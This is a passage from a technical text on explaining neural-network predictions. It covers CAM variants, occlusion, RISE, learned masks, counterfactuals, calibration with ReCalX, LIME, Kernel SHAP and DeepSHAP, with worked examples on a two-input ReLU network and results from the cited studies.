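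Wall and colleagues then examined 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a close relative on vision transformers. Only 26 justified the adaptation or explicitly relied on an earlier one. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 17 cited only the pytorch-grad-cam software. The sample comes from a few open-access venues, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Still, if a paper reports only "Grad-CAM on a ViT", readers cannot reproduce its heat map, and the researchers could have picked the most convincing of more than a hundred maps.

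### Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM

Chattopadhay and colleagues designed Grad-CAM++ (2018) for images with several objects of the same kind. Grad-CAM's plain average can give a low weight to a feature map that responds to a small object, because most of the cells contribute little. Grad-CAM++ instead uses a weighted sum of the positive gradients, with larger weights for cells that matter more to the score. It ignores negative gradients, so the second feature map in the example gets a weight of zero.

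Score-CAM, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the gradients with extra runs of the network. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the image by it, which leaves visible only the regions where that feature map is active. The network then scores each masked image, and a softmax turns the scores for the label into weights. VGG-16 has 512 feature maps in its last convolutional layer, so one explanation takes more than 500 forward passes, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

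In the example, the first mask shows only the top left of the image and the second only the bottom right. If the masked images score 2 and 0 for the label, the softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the map has 0.88 at top left and 0.24 at bottom right. Grad-CAM gave the second feature map a negative weight and clipped its region to zero, but Score-CAM cannot do this because softmax weights are always positive.

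Score-CAM belongs partly to both the model-driven and data-driven families by Liang's criterion. Like a data-driven method, it measures how altering the input changes the network's output, but it uses the network's feature maps to determine the alterations. It therefore requires access to the network's activations, as TCAV does, but it doesn't need gradients.

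## Occlusion, learned masks and counterfactual inputs

Occlusion, the simplest data-driven method, covers one part of an image with a patch, runs the network again and records how far the score for the label falls. It repeats this, moving the patch a few pixels each time, until the patch has covered the whole image. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a grey square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball".

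They also examined the feature map that responded most strongly to each photograph. In a photograph of a car, this map responded to the lettering, but the prediction worsened most when the square covered a wheel. So a strong activation doesn't show that the output depends on that feature, whereas occlusion tests the dependence directly. Such tests can expose shortcuts. Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021), in *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, describe a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on some of the photographs. It would miss a horse without the tag and label a car with the tag as a horse.

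At the input (1, 1), the example network ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1) has occlusion scores of (2, 1) if the replacement value is 0 and (1, 0.5) if it is 0.5. The replacement value acts as the baseline, so occlusion with a black patch gives a score of zero to parts of the image that are already black, as integrated gradients does with a black baseline.

Covering one part of an image at a time can miss features that can substitute for each other. Suppose an image shows two dogs and either is enough for the label "dog", as in max(x1, x2) at (1, 1). Covering either dog leaves the output at 1, so both get a score of zero. Testing every combination of parts would reveal this, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra part and reaches about 563 trillion for an image divided into 49 parts.

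Even covering one patch at a time is slow. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch of 64 by 64 pixels that moves 8 pixels at a time has 21 positions in each direction, so it takes 441 forward passes, plus one for the original image. A gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass. Moving the patch one pixel at a time would take 25,921 passes. The patch size also affects the map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 a good trade-off between sharpness and smoothness.

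### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many parts of the image at once, at random. The name stands for randomized input sampling for explanation, and the method has four steps:

1. Fill a grid of 7 by 7 cells with zeros and ones at random, each with probability 1/2.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, with soft edges between cells, and crop it at a random position.
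3. Multiply the image by this mask, which blacks out the regions with zeros, and run the network.
4. Repeat with N masks and average the masks, giving each a weight equal to the score of its masked image.

In symbols, the value at pixel u is

S(u) = 1/(N·p) · Σ f(x ⊙ Mk) · Mk(u), for k = 1 to N

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and p is the average mask value, here 1/2. If we ignore the soft edges, this is roughly the average score of the masked images in which pixel u stays visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out.

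The example network outputs 1 or 2 when x1 is visible, and 0 or 2 when x2 is visible. If all four on–off masks are equally likely, x1 scores 1.5 and x2 scores 1. An input that the network ignored would score 0.75, the average output over all four masks. A positive RISE score therefore doesn't mean that a feature raised the output, and only comparisons between scores are informative.

Petsiuk and colleagues use a coarse grid because masking each pixel separately can cause erratic outputs and would require far more samples. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, another image classifier, and some maps were still noisy. ResNet50 detected a cow in one photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep. The researchers suggest the training data may have contained few black sheep.

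### Learned masks

Instead of sampling masks, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the smallest deletion that destroys the prediction. Their mask m has a value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep) at each pixel u, and deleting usually means blurring. The search minimizes

λ1 · Σ (1 − m(u)) + λ2 · Σ |∇m(u)|³ + average of f(masked image)

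- The first term penalizes the deleted area. Without it, the mask could simply delete the whole image.
- The second term penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values, which discourages jagged shapes and fine patterns.
- The third term is the score for the label, averaged over random shifts of the image by up to 3 pixels. A mask that works only in one exact position gains little.

The weights λ1 and λ2 set the balance. Fong and Vedaldi also rule out fine detail by learning the mask on a 28 by 28 grid and then enlarging it. These precautions matter because the search readily finds quirks of the network. With penalties ten times weaker than usual, one mask had swirls along the rim of a cup. Another, which replaced regions with a constant colour instead of blurring them, had sharp shapes in the sky and missed the pole it should have deleted.

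In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each object by hand and found that the spoon mattered more. The training photographs for this label seem to contain more spoons than jars.

In the example network, such a mask gives x2 no credit, although removing x2 alone would halve the output. With two inputs and deletion to zero, the smoothness term and the shifts are irrelevant, so the search minimizes λ1·((1 − m1) + (1 − m2)) + ReLU(2·m1 + m2 − 1). When λ1 is between 0 and 2, the best mask is (0, 1), which deletes x1 and keeps x2. When λ1 is above 2, the best mask deletes nothing.

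Fong and Vedaldi also describe the reverse search, which looks for the smallest part of the image that preserves the score. On the example network, this search keeps both inputs if the weight on area is below 1 and neither if it is above 1, and no weight makes it keep only x1.

In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) remove this problem by fixing in advance the area that the mask keeps. If the mask must keep exactly half of the example network's inputs, it keeps x1, which gives an output of 1. For photographs, they compute masks that keep between 5% and 80% of the image. Among the masks whose visible part scores at least as high as the whole image, they choose the one that keeps the least.

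For one photograph of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole photograph. The rest of the image may have counted against the label, or the mask may have found a shape that happens to suit the network, and the score is consistent with both explanations.

Fong and colleagues also compared methods on PASCAL VOC photographs by how often the map's highest point lay on the labelled object.

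| Method | Usual computation per map | VGG-16 (%) | ResNet50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre of the image | none | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward and part of 1 backward pass | 86.6 | 90.4 |
| RISE | 4,000–8,000 forward passes | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Fixed-area masks | 1,600 forward and backward passes per area | 88.0 | 88.9 |

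This test measures location, not faithfulness, but Grad-CAM does about as well on it as the two methods that alter the image. Knowing a method's family would have helped to predict how much computation it needs, but not its accuracy. The learned masks also do not fit neatly into the data-driven family, since the search for them uses the network's gradient at every step.

### Counterfactual inputs

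A counterfactual explanation might tell a refused loan applicant what income would have been enough. To find the nearest input x′ that gives a desired output y′, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, minimize

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where d measures the distance from the original input x. They raise λ until the output is close enough to y′. The applicant doesn't need access to the network, but whoever runs the search usually does, because it uses the same gradient-based software that trains networks.

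For the example network at (1, 1), the nearest input by straight-line distance with an output of 0 is (0.2, 0.6). Reaching it lowers x1 by 0.8 and x2 by 0.4, the same 2:1 ratio as the gradient. If distance is instead the sum of the sizes of the changes to x1 and x2, the nearest such input is (0, 1), which changes only x1. Its distance is 1, compared with 1.2 for (0.2, 0.6).

Wachter and colleagues prefer the second kind of distance because it tends to change few features, which makes the explanation easier to follow. They also divide each change by how much the feature typically varies in the data. This matters when features have different scales, as in their network that predicts law students' first-year grades. One below-average student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an entrance-exam score of 18.3, and they asked what values would lead to an average prediction. Using squared distance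 without rescaling gave a grade-point average of 8.4, far above the usual maximum of 4. Rescaling gave a grade-point average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

The same network took race as an input, coded 0 for white and 1 for black. For the black students in the example, the nearest counterfactuals changed their race to white, which is direct evidence that the prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the prediction was independent of race, because it describes only one of many ways to change the output.

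### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. In one case that Ivanovs and colleagues cite, a network classified a Stop sign with a few black and white stickers as a speed-limit sign. Finding the smallest such change is the same mathematical problem as finding a counterfactual. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, say the two are formally equivalent but differ in what the changes mean. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

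*Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals partly by intent, since an adversarial example is meant to fool the model and a counterfactual is meant to explain it. Someone who has only the altered input can't tell what the intent was, so it is more useful to ask whether a person can describe the change and whether the altered input could occur in reality. If x1 and x2 are switches that can only be 0 or 1, then (0.2, 0.6) exploits the network's behaviour on impossible inputs, while (0, 1) shows that turning off x1 changes the prediction.

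Images make both conditions hard to meet. Changing thousands of pixels by invisible amounts can produce an image slightly outside the range of real photographs. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought that counterfactuals for images needed more research before anyone could rely on them. An adversarial example still shows how the network behaves, which may be exactly what an engineer testing its robustness wants, but it doesn't show what would have to be different in the world for the output to change.

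### Unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to all of these methods is that the altered inputs are unlike the training data. Few training photographs contain a large grey square, so when the score falls, the square may have hidden evidence or just disrupted the network. A mask can also create evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the visible region on a plain background is oval, the classifier may label it a balloon. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) raises the same problem with single-colour patches on satellite images.

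If x1 and x2 were always equal in the training data, the network ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 − 1) would give the same output as the example network for every training input. Its occlusion scores at (1, 1) would be (1, 2) instead of (2, 1), and the difference would come entirely from inputs that never occurred in training. This matters if the network could receive such inputs in use.

Blurring is the remedy that needs the least computation, and Fong and Vedaldi found that it caused fewer artefacts than noise or a constant colour. But Petsiuk and colleagues note that a good classifier can often use the surroundings of a small blurred region to infer what it contained, so blurring may remove too little information.

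Generative infilling uses a second network to fill the hidden region with plausible content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical studies that replace tumours or lesions with healthy tissue. Healthy tissue works well as a baseline because it is clear what the image should show when the tumour or lesion is absent. In other images, the second network may restore the very feature that the mask hid, such as a dog's ear. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reduces this risk by enlarging the masks to cover leftover outlines as well.

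Larger masks can't solve the problem when other features reveal the hidden one. If x1 and x2 always match, a perfect infilling model replaces a hidden x1 with 1, because x2 is 1. The output stays at 2. The same happens when x2 is hidden, so both inputs get a score of zero.

*Activation-Deactivation* (2025) leaves the image unchanged and switches off the parts of the network that process the region occlusion would hide. This avoids unnatural pixels but, unlike occlusion, requires access to the network's internals.

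An engineer can retrain the network on masked images, so that masked inputs resemble its training data, or remove a feature from all the training data and measure how much worse a newly trained network performs. Both methods produce a different network from the one that needs explaining. In the example with matching inputs, a network trained without x1 could rely on x2 and lose no accuracy, which would make x1 look unimportant even though the original network gives it twice the weight of x2.

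### Calibrating the network for altered inputs

In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) keep the original network and correct its confidence. In a calibrated network, for example, 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. Decker and colleagues found that image classifiers were often badly calibrated on masked or blurred images, so a drop in probability could be a poor measure of how much evidence the alteration had removed.

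Their method, ReCalX, builds on temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw label scores by a number T before the softmax turns them into probabilities. With two labels whose raw scores are 4 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.98 if T = 1 and 0.88 if T = 2. Changing T never changes the order of the labels. Ordinary temperature scaling fits one T on unaltered images. ReCalX sorts altered images into ranges by the share of features the mask changed, and fits a separate T for each range. For each range, Decker and colleagues used 2,000 altered inputs made from 200 originals.

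They then measured calibration error on ImageNet photographs. A perfectly calibrated network has an error of 0. The table gives the highest error across the different amounts of masking or blurring.

| Network | Zeros, uncorrected | Zeros, single T | Zeros, ReCalX | Blur, uncorrected | Blur, ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 | 0.416 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 | 0.071 | 0.009 |
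| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.010 |

Fitting a single T on unaltered images made the vision transformer (ViT) worse. In the uncorrected columns, blurring greatly reduced the error for three of the networks but made almost no difference for ResNet50.

Better calibration doesn't guarantee better explanations, so Decker and colleagues tested the explanations separately. On the vision transformer, they explained predictions by replacing features with zeros one at a time. A tiny change to the input changed these explanations by 0.88 on average with ReCalX, compared with 1.04 without it. They also ranked the features of several tabular datasets, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained. On electricity data, removing the top three features raised the network's error measure by 33% with ReCalX's ranking, compared with 24% with the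 original ranking. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) also reports that ReCalX's explanations match human perception and object positions more closely, but this is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

The theoretical support is weaker than the experiments. Decker and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average squared difference between the actual scores and those from a perfectly calibrated network. At 95% confidence, the bound is at least 4.9. Occlusion scores are drops in probability, which lie between −1 and 1, so their squared difference cannot exceed 4 and the bound gives no information about them.

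ReCalX can also give credit to regions the network ignores. Suppose T is 1 for unaltered images and 2 for images with half of their area covered. If the network ignores the covered half, its raw scores stay at 4 and 0, but the probability still falls from 0.98 to 0.88. Lower confidence is appropriate on average, because the network is less often right when half of an image is missing, but a local explanation is supposed to identify what mattered in this image.

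## LIME and Shapley values

Like RISE, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides random parts of an image. It then fits a linear model to the network's outputs and uses the coefficients as the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to need no access to the network's internals.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation for one post listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. They also trained a deliberately bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted this classifier and 12 suspected that it used the snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted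 it and 25 mentioned the snow.

### How LIME works

For an image, the method has five steps:

1. Divide the image into segments, usually superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Each segment is now a feature that can be on or off.
2. Draw N random combinations of on and off, and grey out the segments that are off.
3. Run the network on each altered image and record the score for the label.
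4. Give each altered image a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original. The kernel width, σ, determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a surrogate model, g(z) = b0 + b1·z1 + b2·z2 + …, where each z is 1 if its segment is on and 0 if it is off. The fit minimizes the weighted sum of (network's score − g(z))².

The coefficients b1, b2 and so on are the segments' scores. To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues first use the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, to select a few segments (10 in their image example). Explaining one prediction of the Inception network took them about 10 minutes.

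In the example network, ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1), each input can serve as a segment, with 0 meaning off. The output is 0 with both inputs off, 1 with only x1 on, 0 with only x2 on and 2 with both on. If all four combinations have equal weight, each coefficient is the average effect of switching an input on. Switching on x1 adds 2 if x2 is on and 1 if x2 is off, so x1 scores 1.5. Switching on x2 adds 1 if x1 is on and 0 if x1 is off, so x2 scores 0.5. The surrogate is −0.25 + 1.5·z1 + 0.5·z2. It misses all four outputs by 0.25, including the output being explained, because no linear function reproduces the ReLU.

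LIME normally uses a kernel that gives altered inputs less weight than the original. Halving the weight for each removed input changes the scores to (1.67, 0.67), which sum to 2.33 instead of 2, so LIME doesn't guarantee completeness. As the kernel narrows further, the scores approach the occlusion scores, (2, 1). The kernel width therefore affects what the scores mean, even when the software tries every combination.

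The choice of features also limits what LIME can find. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that the presence or absence of superpixels can't explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro".

For tables of numbers, LIME draws new feature values instead of switching features off. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, notes that the standard software first sorts each continuous feature into four bins by default. Without binning, a coefficient is a slope, so a high score means that the output is sensitive to the feature, not that the feature contributed much to it.

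### Why two runs can disagree

Images usually have too many segments for the software to try every combination, so it draws a random sample. Missing a single combination already changes the scores for the example network:

| Combination missing from the sample | Scores with equal weights |
|---|---|
| None | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Only x1 on | (2, 0) |
| Only x2 on | (1, 1) |
| Both off | (2, 1) |

If the sample consists of the original input and nine random copies, it misses at least one of the other three combinations about 22% of the time. With 19 random copies, this falls to about 1%. Whenever a combination is missing, the surrogate fits its sample perfectly, because a linear model with three coefficients can pass through any three of the outputs. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that the sample was large enough.

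Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant samples get little weight. Later measurements contradict this. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a recurrent network to predict sepsis from 600 features (25 measurements at each of 24 time points). They ran LIME 20 times on the prediction for each of two patients, with 1,000 altered copies per run. Two runs ranked the same feature first only 37% of the time for one patient and 31% for the other. The top-five lists typically had only one or two features in common.

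LIME can give different explanations for the same input. The usual definition of stability doesn't quite describe this problem. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* calls a method stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs, which is a harder test than giving consistent explanations for the same input.

The number of segments strongly affects how much the runs differ. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained the predictions of a ResNet-50 that classifies scanned documents. They compared two common superpixel methods, Quickshift and SLIC, with boxes around the text and with plain grids. They measured agreement by the rank correlation between the scores from repeated runs, which is 1 if every run puts the segments in the same order. R² is the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the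 surrogate accounts for.

| Segmentation | Agreement between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the good results partly to segments that follow the structure of a document. But the plain grid ignores the text and still has the highest agreement, so having few segments probably matters more. As the grid around the text boxes gets finer, agreement (R²) falls steadily from 0.571 with a single grid cell to 0.244 with a 10 × 10 grid, then rises slightly. The rise may occur because a surrogate with more coefficients can fit more of the noise, just as the surrogate above fits three outputs perfectly.

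They also varied the sample size from 100 to 8,000. Larger samples improved agreement for every segmentation, but segmentations with many segments needed far more samples to reach the same level.

Segments can also be too coarse to isolate a feature. Many documents in this dataset carry identification codes that reveal their class, and networks learn to rely on them. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 sampled documents. With SLIC, the code was among the top five segments in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. The comparison favours text boxes because it includes only documents where they ranked the code first, but it shows that SLIC can hide a shortcut by merging a small code with the surrounding page.

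### Making LIME more stable

The simplest remedy is to fix the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that runs then no longer differ. But a different seed would still give a different explanation, so fixing the seed hides the sampling error without reducing it.

S-LIME, the method that gives the paper by Zhou and colleagues its title, increases the sample until the ranking is secure. The lasso adds features to the surrogate one at a time, each time choosing the feature most correlated with the remaining error. S-LIME tests whether the winner's lead over the runner-up would survive a new sample. If not, it draws a larger one of size

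n′ = n · (Zα / Zp)²

where Zp is the current lead in standard errors and Zα the lead that the test requires. For example, if the lead is 0.8 standard errors and the test requires 1.645, a sample of 1,000 has to grow to about 4,230.

On the sepsis network, S-LIME chose the same top feature in all 20 runs for both patients. The average overlap between the top-five lists (the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists) rose from 0.26 to 1 for one patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for the other. These results required a limit of 100,000 altered copies per run. Without a limit, the test would continue indefinitely if two features were equally important. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with few features may approximate a recurrent network poorly. In that case, S-LIME's explanations would be consistent across runs but inaccurate.

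*GLIME* (2023) draws samples closer to the original image than LIME does. LIME randomly turns off about half of the segments, so most altered images are far from the original and get very small weights. If the software also penalizes large coefficients, the penalty can then outweigh the fit to the data. Because GLIME samples close to the original, it needs far fewer samples for stable results. It also describes the network's behaviour near the original better, since LIME often ends up approximating the network's global behaviour.

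Widening the kernel can also reduce the variation, because more of the sampled points then influence the fit, but the explanation then describes a larger neighbourhood. *OptiLIME* (2020) looks for the width that gives the most stable explanation while keeping an adequate R². It measures stability with two indices from *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020), one for whether repeated runs select the same features and the other for whether they give those features the same coefficients.

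There is still no accepted rule for choosing the kernel width. Green LIME recommends a narrow kernel where the model's output curves sharply, but users rarely know where that is. According to *Regional Explanations* (2026), tuning the width is especially hard with many features. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of LIME's variants, sorts LIME's problems into locality, fidelity, stability and efficiency. Improving one often makes another worse. For example, S-LIME improves stability but needs up to 100 times as many network runs.

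A deterministic version of LIME avoids random copies by grouping training examples into clusters and using those near the input. Zhou and colleagues point out that this requires access to the training data and works poorly if few examples lie nearby.

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) had already warned that fitting LIME's surrogate involves several sources of uncertainty, including random sampling. Drawing more samples doesn't determine which segments or kernel width to use, and a user who changes either is asking a different question about the model.

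### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the average amount that player adds on joining, taken over every order in which the players could join. In an explanation, the features are the players and the rise in output is the winnings.

The two possible orders divide the example network's output into (1, 1) and (2, 0), so the Shapley values are (1.5, 0.5). In general, with M features, the score of feature i is

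φi = Σ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! · [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and f(S) is the output with only the features in S on. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

LIME with equal weights also gave (1.5, 0.5), but the two methods generally agree only when there are one or two features. Suppose a network outputs 1 when three inputs are all on and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value gives each input 1/3, so the three values add up to 1. LIME with equal weights gives each input 1/4, because switching it on changes the output in only one of the four combinations of the other two.

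Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue that attribution methods should use Shapley values, which they call SHAP values in this setting. They show that among methods that fit a linear model to on–off features, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The first is completeness, which they call "local accuracy". The second is that features absent from the input get a score of zero. The third is consistency, which means that if a feature adds at least as much in one network as in another, whichever other features are on, its score in the first network must be at least as high as in the second.

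Integrated gradients satisfies completeness but not consistency. The function x1 + x1·x2 has the same four on–off outputs as the example network, so consistency requires the same scores for both. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, 0.5) for this function and (1.33, 0.67) for the example network, because it also uses the gradient at partly switched-on inputs, such as (0.5, 0.5). Using these gradients is reasonable if the inputs are pixel brightnesses, which can take half their value, but less so if they record whether a word is present. Integrated gradients and Shapley values each have a uniqueness proof, and the proofs don't conflict because they start from different requirements.

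### Kernel SHAP

Computing Shapley values directly requires the output for every combination of features. Kernel SHAP estimates them from a sample, using the same kind of regression as LIME. Lundberg and Lee showed that the regression returns exact Shapley values if it includes every combination, has no penalty on the coefficients and gives each combination with s of the M features on the weight

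(M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, which forces the surrogate to match those two outputs exactly.

For the example network, this means that b0 = 0 and b1 + b2 = 2. In the other two combinations, the network outputs 1 with only x1 on and 0 with only x2 on, so b1 = 1 and b2 = 0 would fit both outputs exactly. These values sum to 1 less than the required total. The two combinations have equal weight, so the regression splits the shortfall equally, which gives (1.5, 0.5).

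Kernel SHAP and LIME weight feature combinations differently, which affects what "local" means. LIME gives the least weight to nearly empty inputs, while Kernel SHAP gives them as much weight as nearly complete ones. With 10 features, Kernel SHAP gives a combination with one or nine features on a weight of 0.1, but a combination with five on a weight of only 0.0014. Kernel SHAP's scores are local because they explain one prediction, but they don't describe the network's behaviour near the input. They also depend heavily on how the network responds to images with almost everything hidden, which are unlikely to have appeared in its training data.

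Kernel SHAP's scores also vary between runs. For the example network, the scores are (1, 1) if the sample includes x1 alone but not x2 alone, and (2, 0) if it includes x2 alone but not x1 alone. Both pairs add up to 2 because the regression enforces that total for any sample. Completeness therefore cannot be used to check whether the sample was large enough, although it is a useful check on integrated gradients.

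Patel measured how much both methods vary between runs on a random forest, a collection of decision trees, that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Over 120 people, the median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. The score for age, as a share of the total attribution, varied about five times as much between runs with LIME as with Kernel SHAP.

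The comparison favored Kernel SHAP, which used 60,000 inputs (1,500 combinations of features, each with 40 sets of replacement values), while LIME used 5,000. The model also has only 12 features, so Kernel SHAP could try more than a third of the 4,096 possible combinations. An image with 50 segments has far too many combinations for such coverage.

Patel also tested how rounding people's ages into bins changed the score for age. The change was larger than the difference between two ordinary runs in all six versions of the test with Kernel SHAP, but in only two with LIME. Someone who compared one LIME explanation from before the rounding with one from after it could easily have mistaken sampling noise for an effect.

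### What replaces an absent feature

SHAP replaces absent features with values from a set of background examples, which act as baselines, and averages the resulting outputs. The replacement values can depend on the features that are present or be independent of them. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using dependent replacements, averaging the output over inputs that share the known features. To make the calculation practical, they then assume that the features are independent, so the replacement values no longer depend on the features that are present.

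The difference matters when features are related. Suppose x1 and x2 always match in the training data, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally common. The average output is 1, so the scores for (1, 1) must add up to 1. Here are the average outputs for each set of known features:

| Known features | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| x1 = 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| x2 = 1 | 1 | 2 |
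| Both | 2 | 2 |
| **Shapley values** | **(0.75, 0.25)** | **(0.5, 0.5)** |

With independent replacement, x1 gets three times the score of x2, but the calculation uses the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. With conditional replacement, knowing either feature reveals the other, so both get the same score.

The network ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 − 1) behaves identically on the training data. Independent replacement reverses the scores to (0.25, 0.75), while conditional replacement still gives (0.5, 0.5). The conditional scores would stay the same even for 2·x1, a network that ignores x2. This is a problem for an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses a particular feature. It is less of a problem for a doctor who wants to know which test results are informative about the prediction, since two matching results are equally informative.

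Patel describes both sides of this dispute. Aas and colleagues found that assuming independence gives inaccurate Shapley values when features depend on each other, and proposed conditional alternatives. Chen and colleagues argued that the two versions suit different questions, one being "true to the model" and the other "true to the data", and that neither is always right. Their position fits the example well, because a difference from the conditional Shapley values is an error only if someone wanted those values.

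Slack and colleagues showed that unrealistic inputs also make it possible to deliberately deceive both LIME and SHAP. A dishonest lender could build a model that recognises the artificial inputs these methods generate and applies a harmless rule to them, while applying a discriminatory rule to real applicants. The explanations would then describe the harmless rule.

### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP estimates the same Shapley values by working backward through a neural network. Like DeepLIFT, it combines multipliers from layer to layer, but it derives each one from the Shapley values of one small component, such as a weighted sum, a ReLU or a maximum. The baseline is the average input. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had already described DeepLIFT's scores as the Shapley values of a linearized version of the network.

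Lundberg and Lee described three men who answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and share a prize of $1 for each correct answer by the best of them, which comes to $5. The prize depends on the maximum score, so its gradient would credit the first man with everything. The Shapley value gives him $3, the average of the $5 he adds if he joins before the second man and the $1 he adds if he joins after. The second man gets $2 and the third gets nothing. When Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide the prize, the answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods. This shows that the division is plausible, but not that SHAP's explanations are faithful to the model.

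Exact Shapley values for a network's components don't generally combine into exact Shapley values for the whole network. With a baseline of (0, 0), the example network is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. The ReLU has only one input, so that input receives all the credit for the output's rise from 0 to 2. The ReLU's multiplier is 2/3, as with DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, so DeepSHAP's scores are (1.33, 0.67), whereas the true Shapley values are (1.5, 0.5).

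A data-driven and a model-driven method can therefore estimate the same quantity with different kinds of error. Kernel SHAP's error is random and shrinks as the sample grows. DeepSHAP's error comes from treating the network as a chain of simple parts, so rerunning the method repeats the error and can't reveal it. But DeepSHAP is much faster. For images of handwritten digits, Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for Kernel SHAP, while DeepSHAP needs only one backward pass per baseline. Different software packages can also return different DeepSHAP scores for the same network.

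### Words and tokens

For text, the features are usually words. Early text classifiers often took only word counts as input, so removing a word meant setting its count to zero, which still gave an ordinary input. Language models also use word order, and a sentence with random gaps is unlike most of the text they trained on.

*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that applies LIME, Kernel SHAP and other methods to language models such as BERT, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. In one example, BERT labels the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" as joyful, and LIME gives "thrilled" the highest score. When a model generates text, each output token is a separate prediction with its own explanation, so the user selects which token to explain.

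The library can score tokens, words or sentences, and it defaults to words because fragments of words are hard to interpret. The choice of unit also affects how much credit each word gets. Suppose a network outputs 1 if two words are both present in full and 0 otherwise. Each word then has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the first word consists of two tokens, the second is a single token, and the user scores tokens instead, each of the three tokens gets 1/3. The first word's total is then 2/3, twice the second's, only because the model's vocabulary splits it in two.

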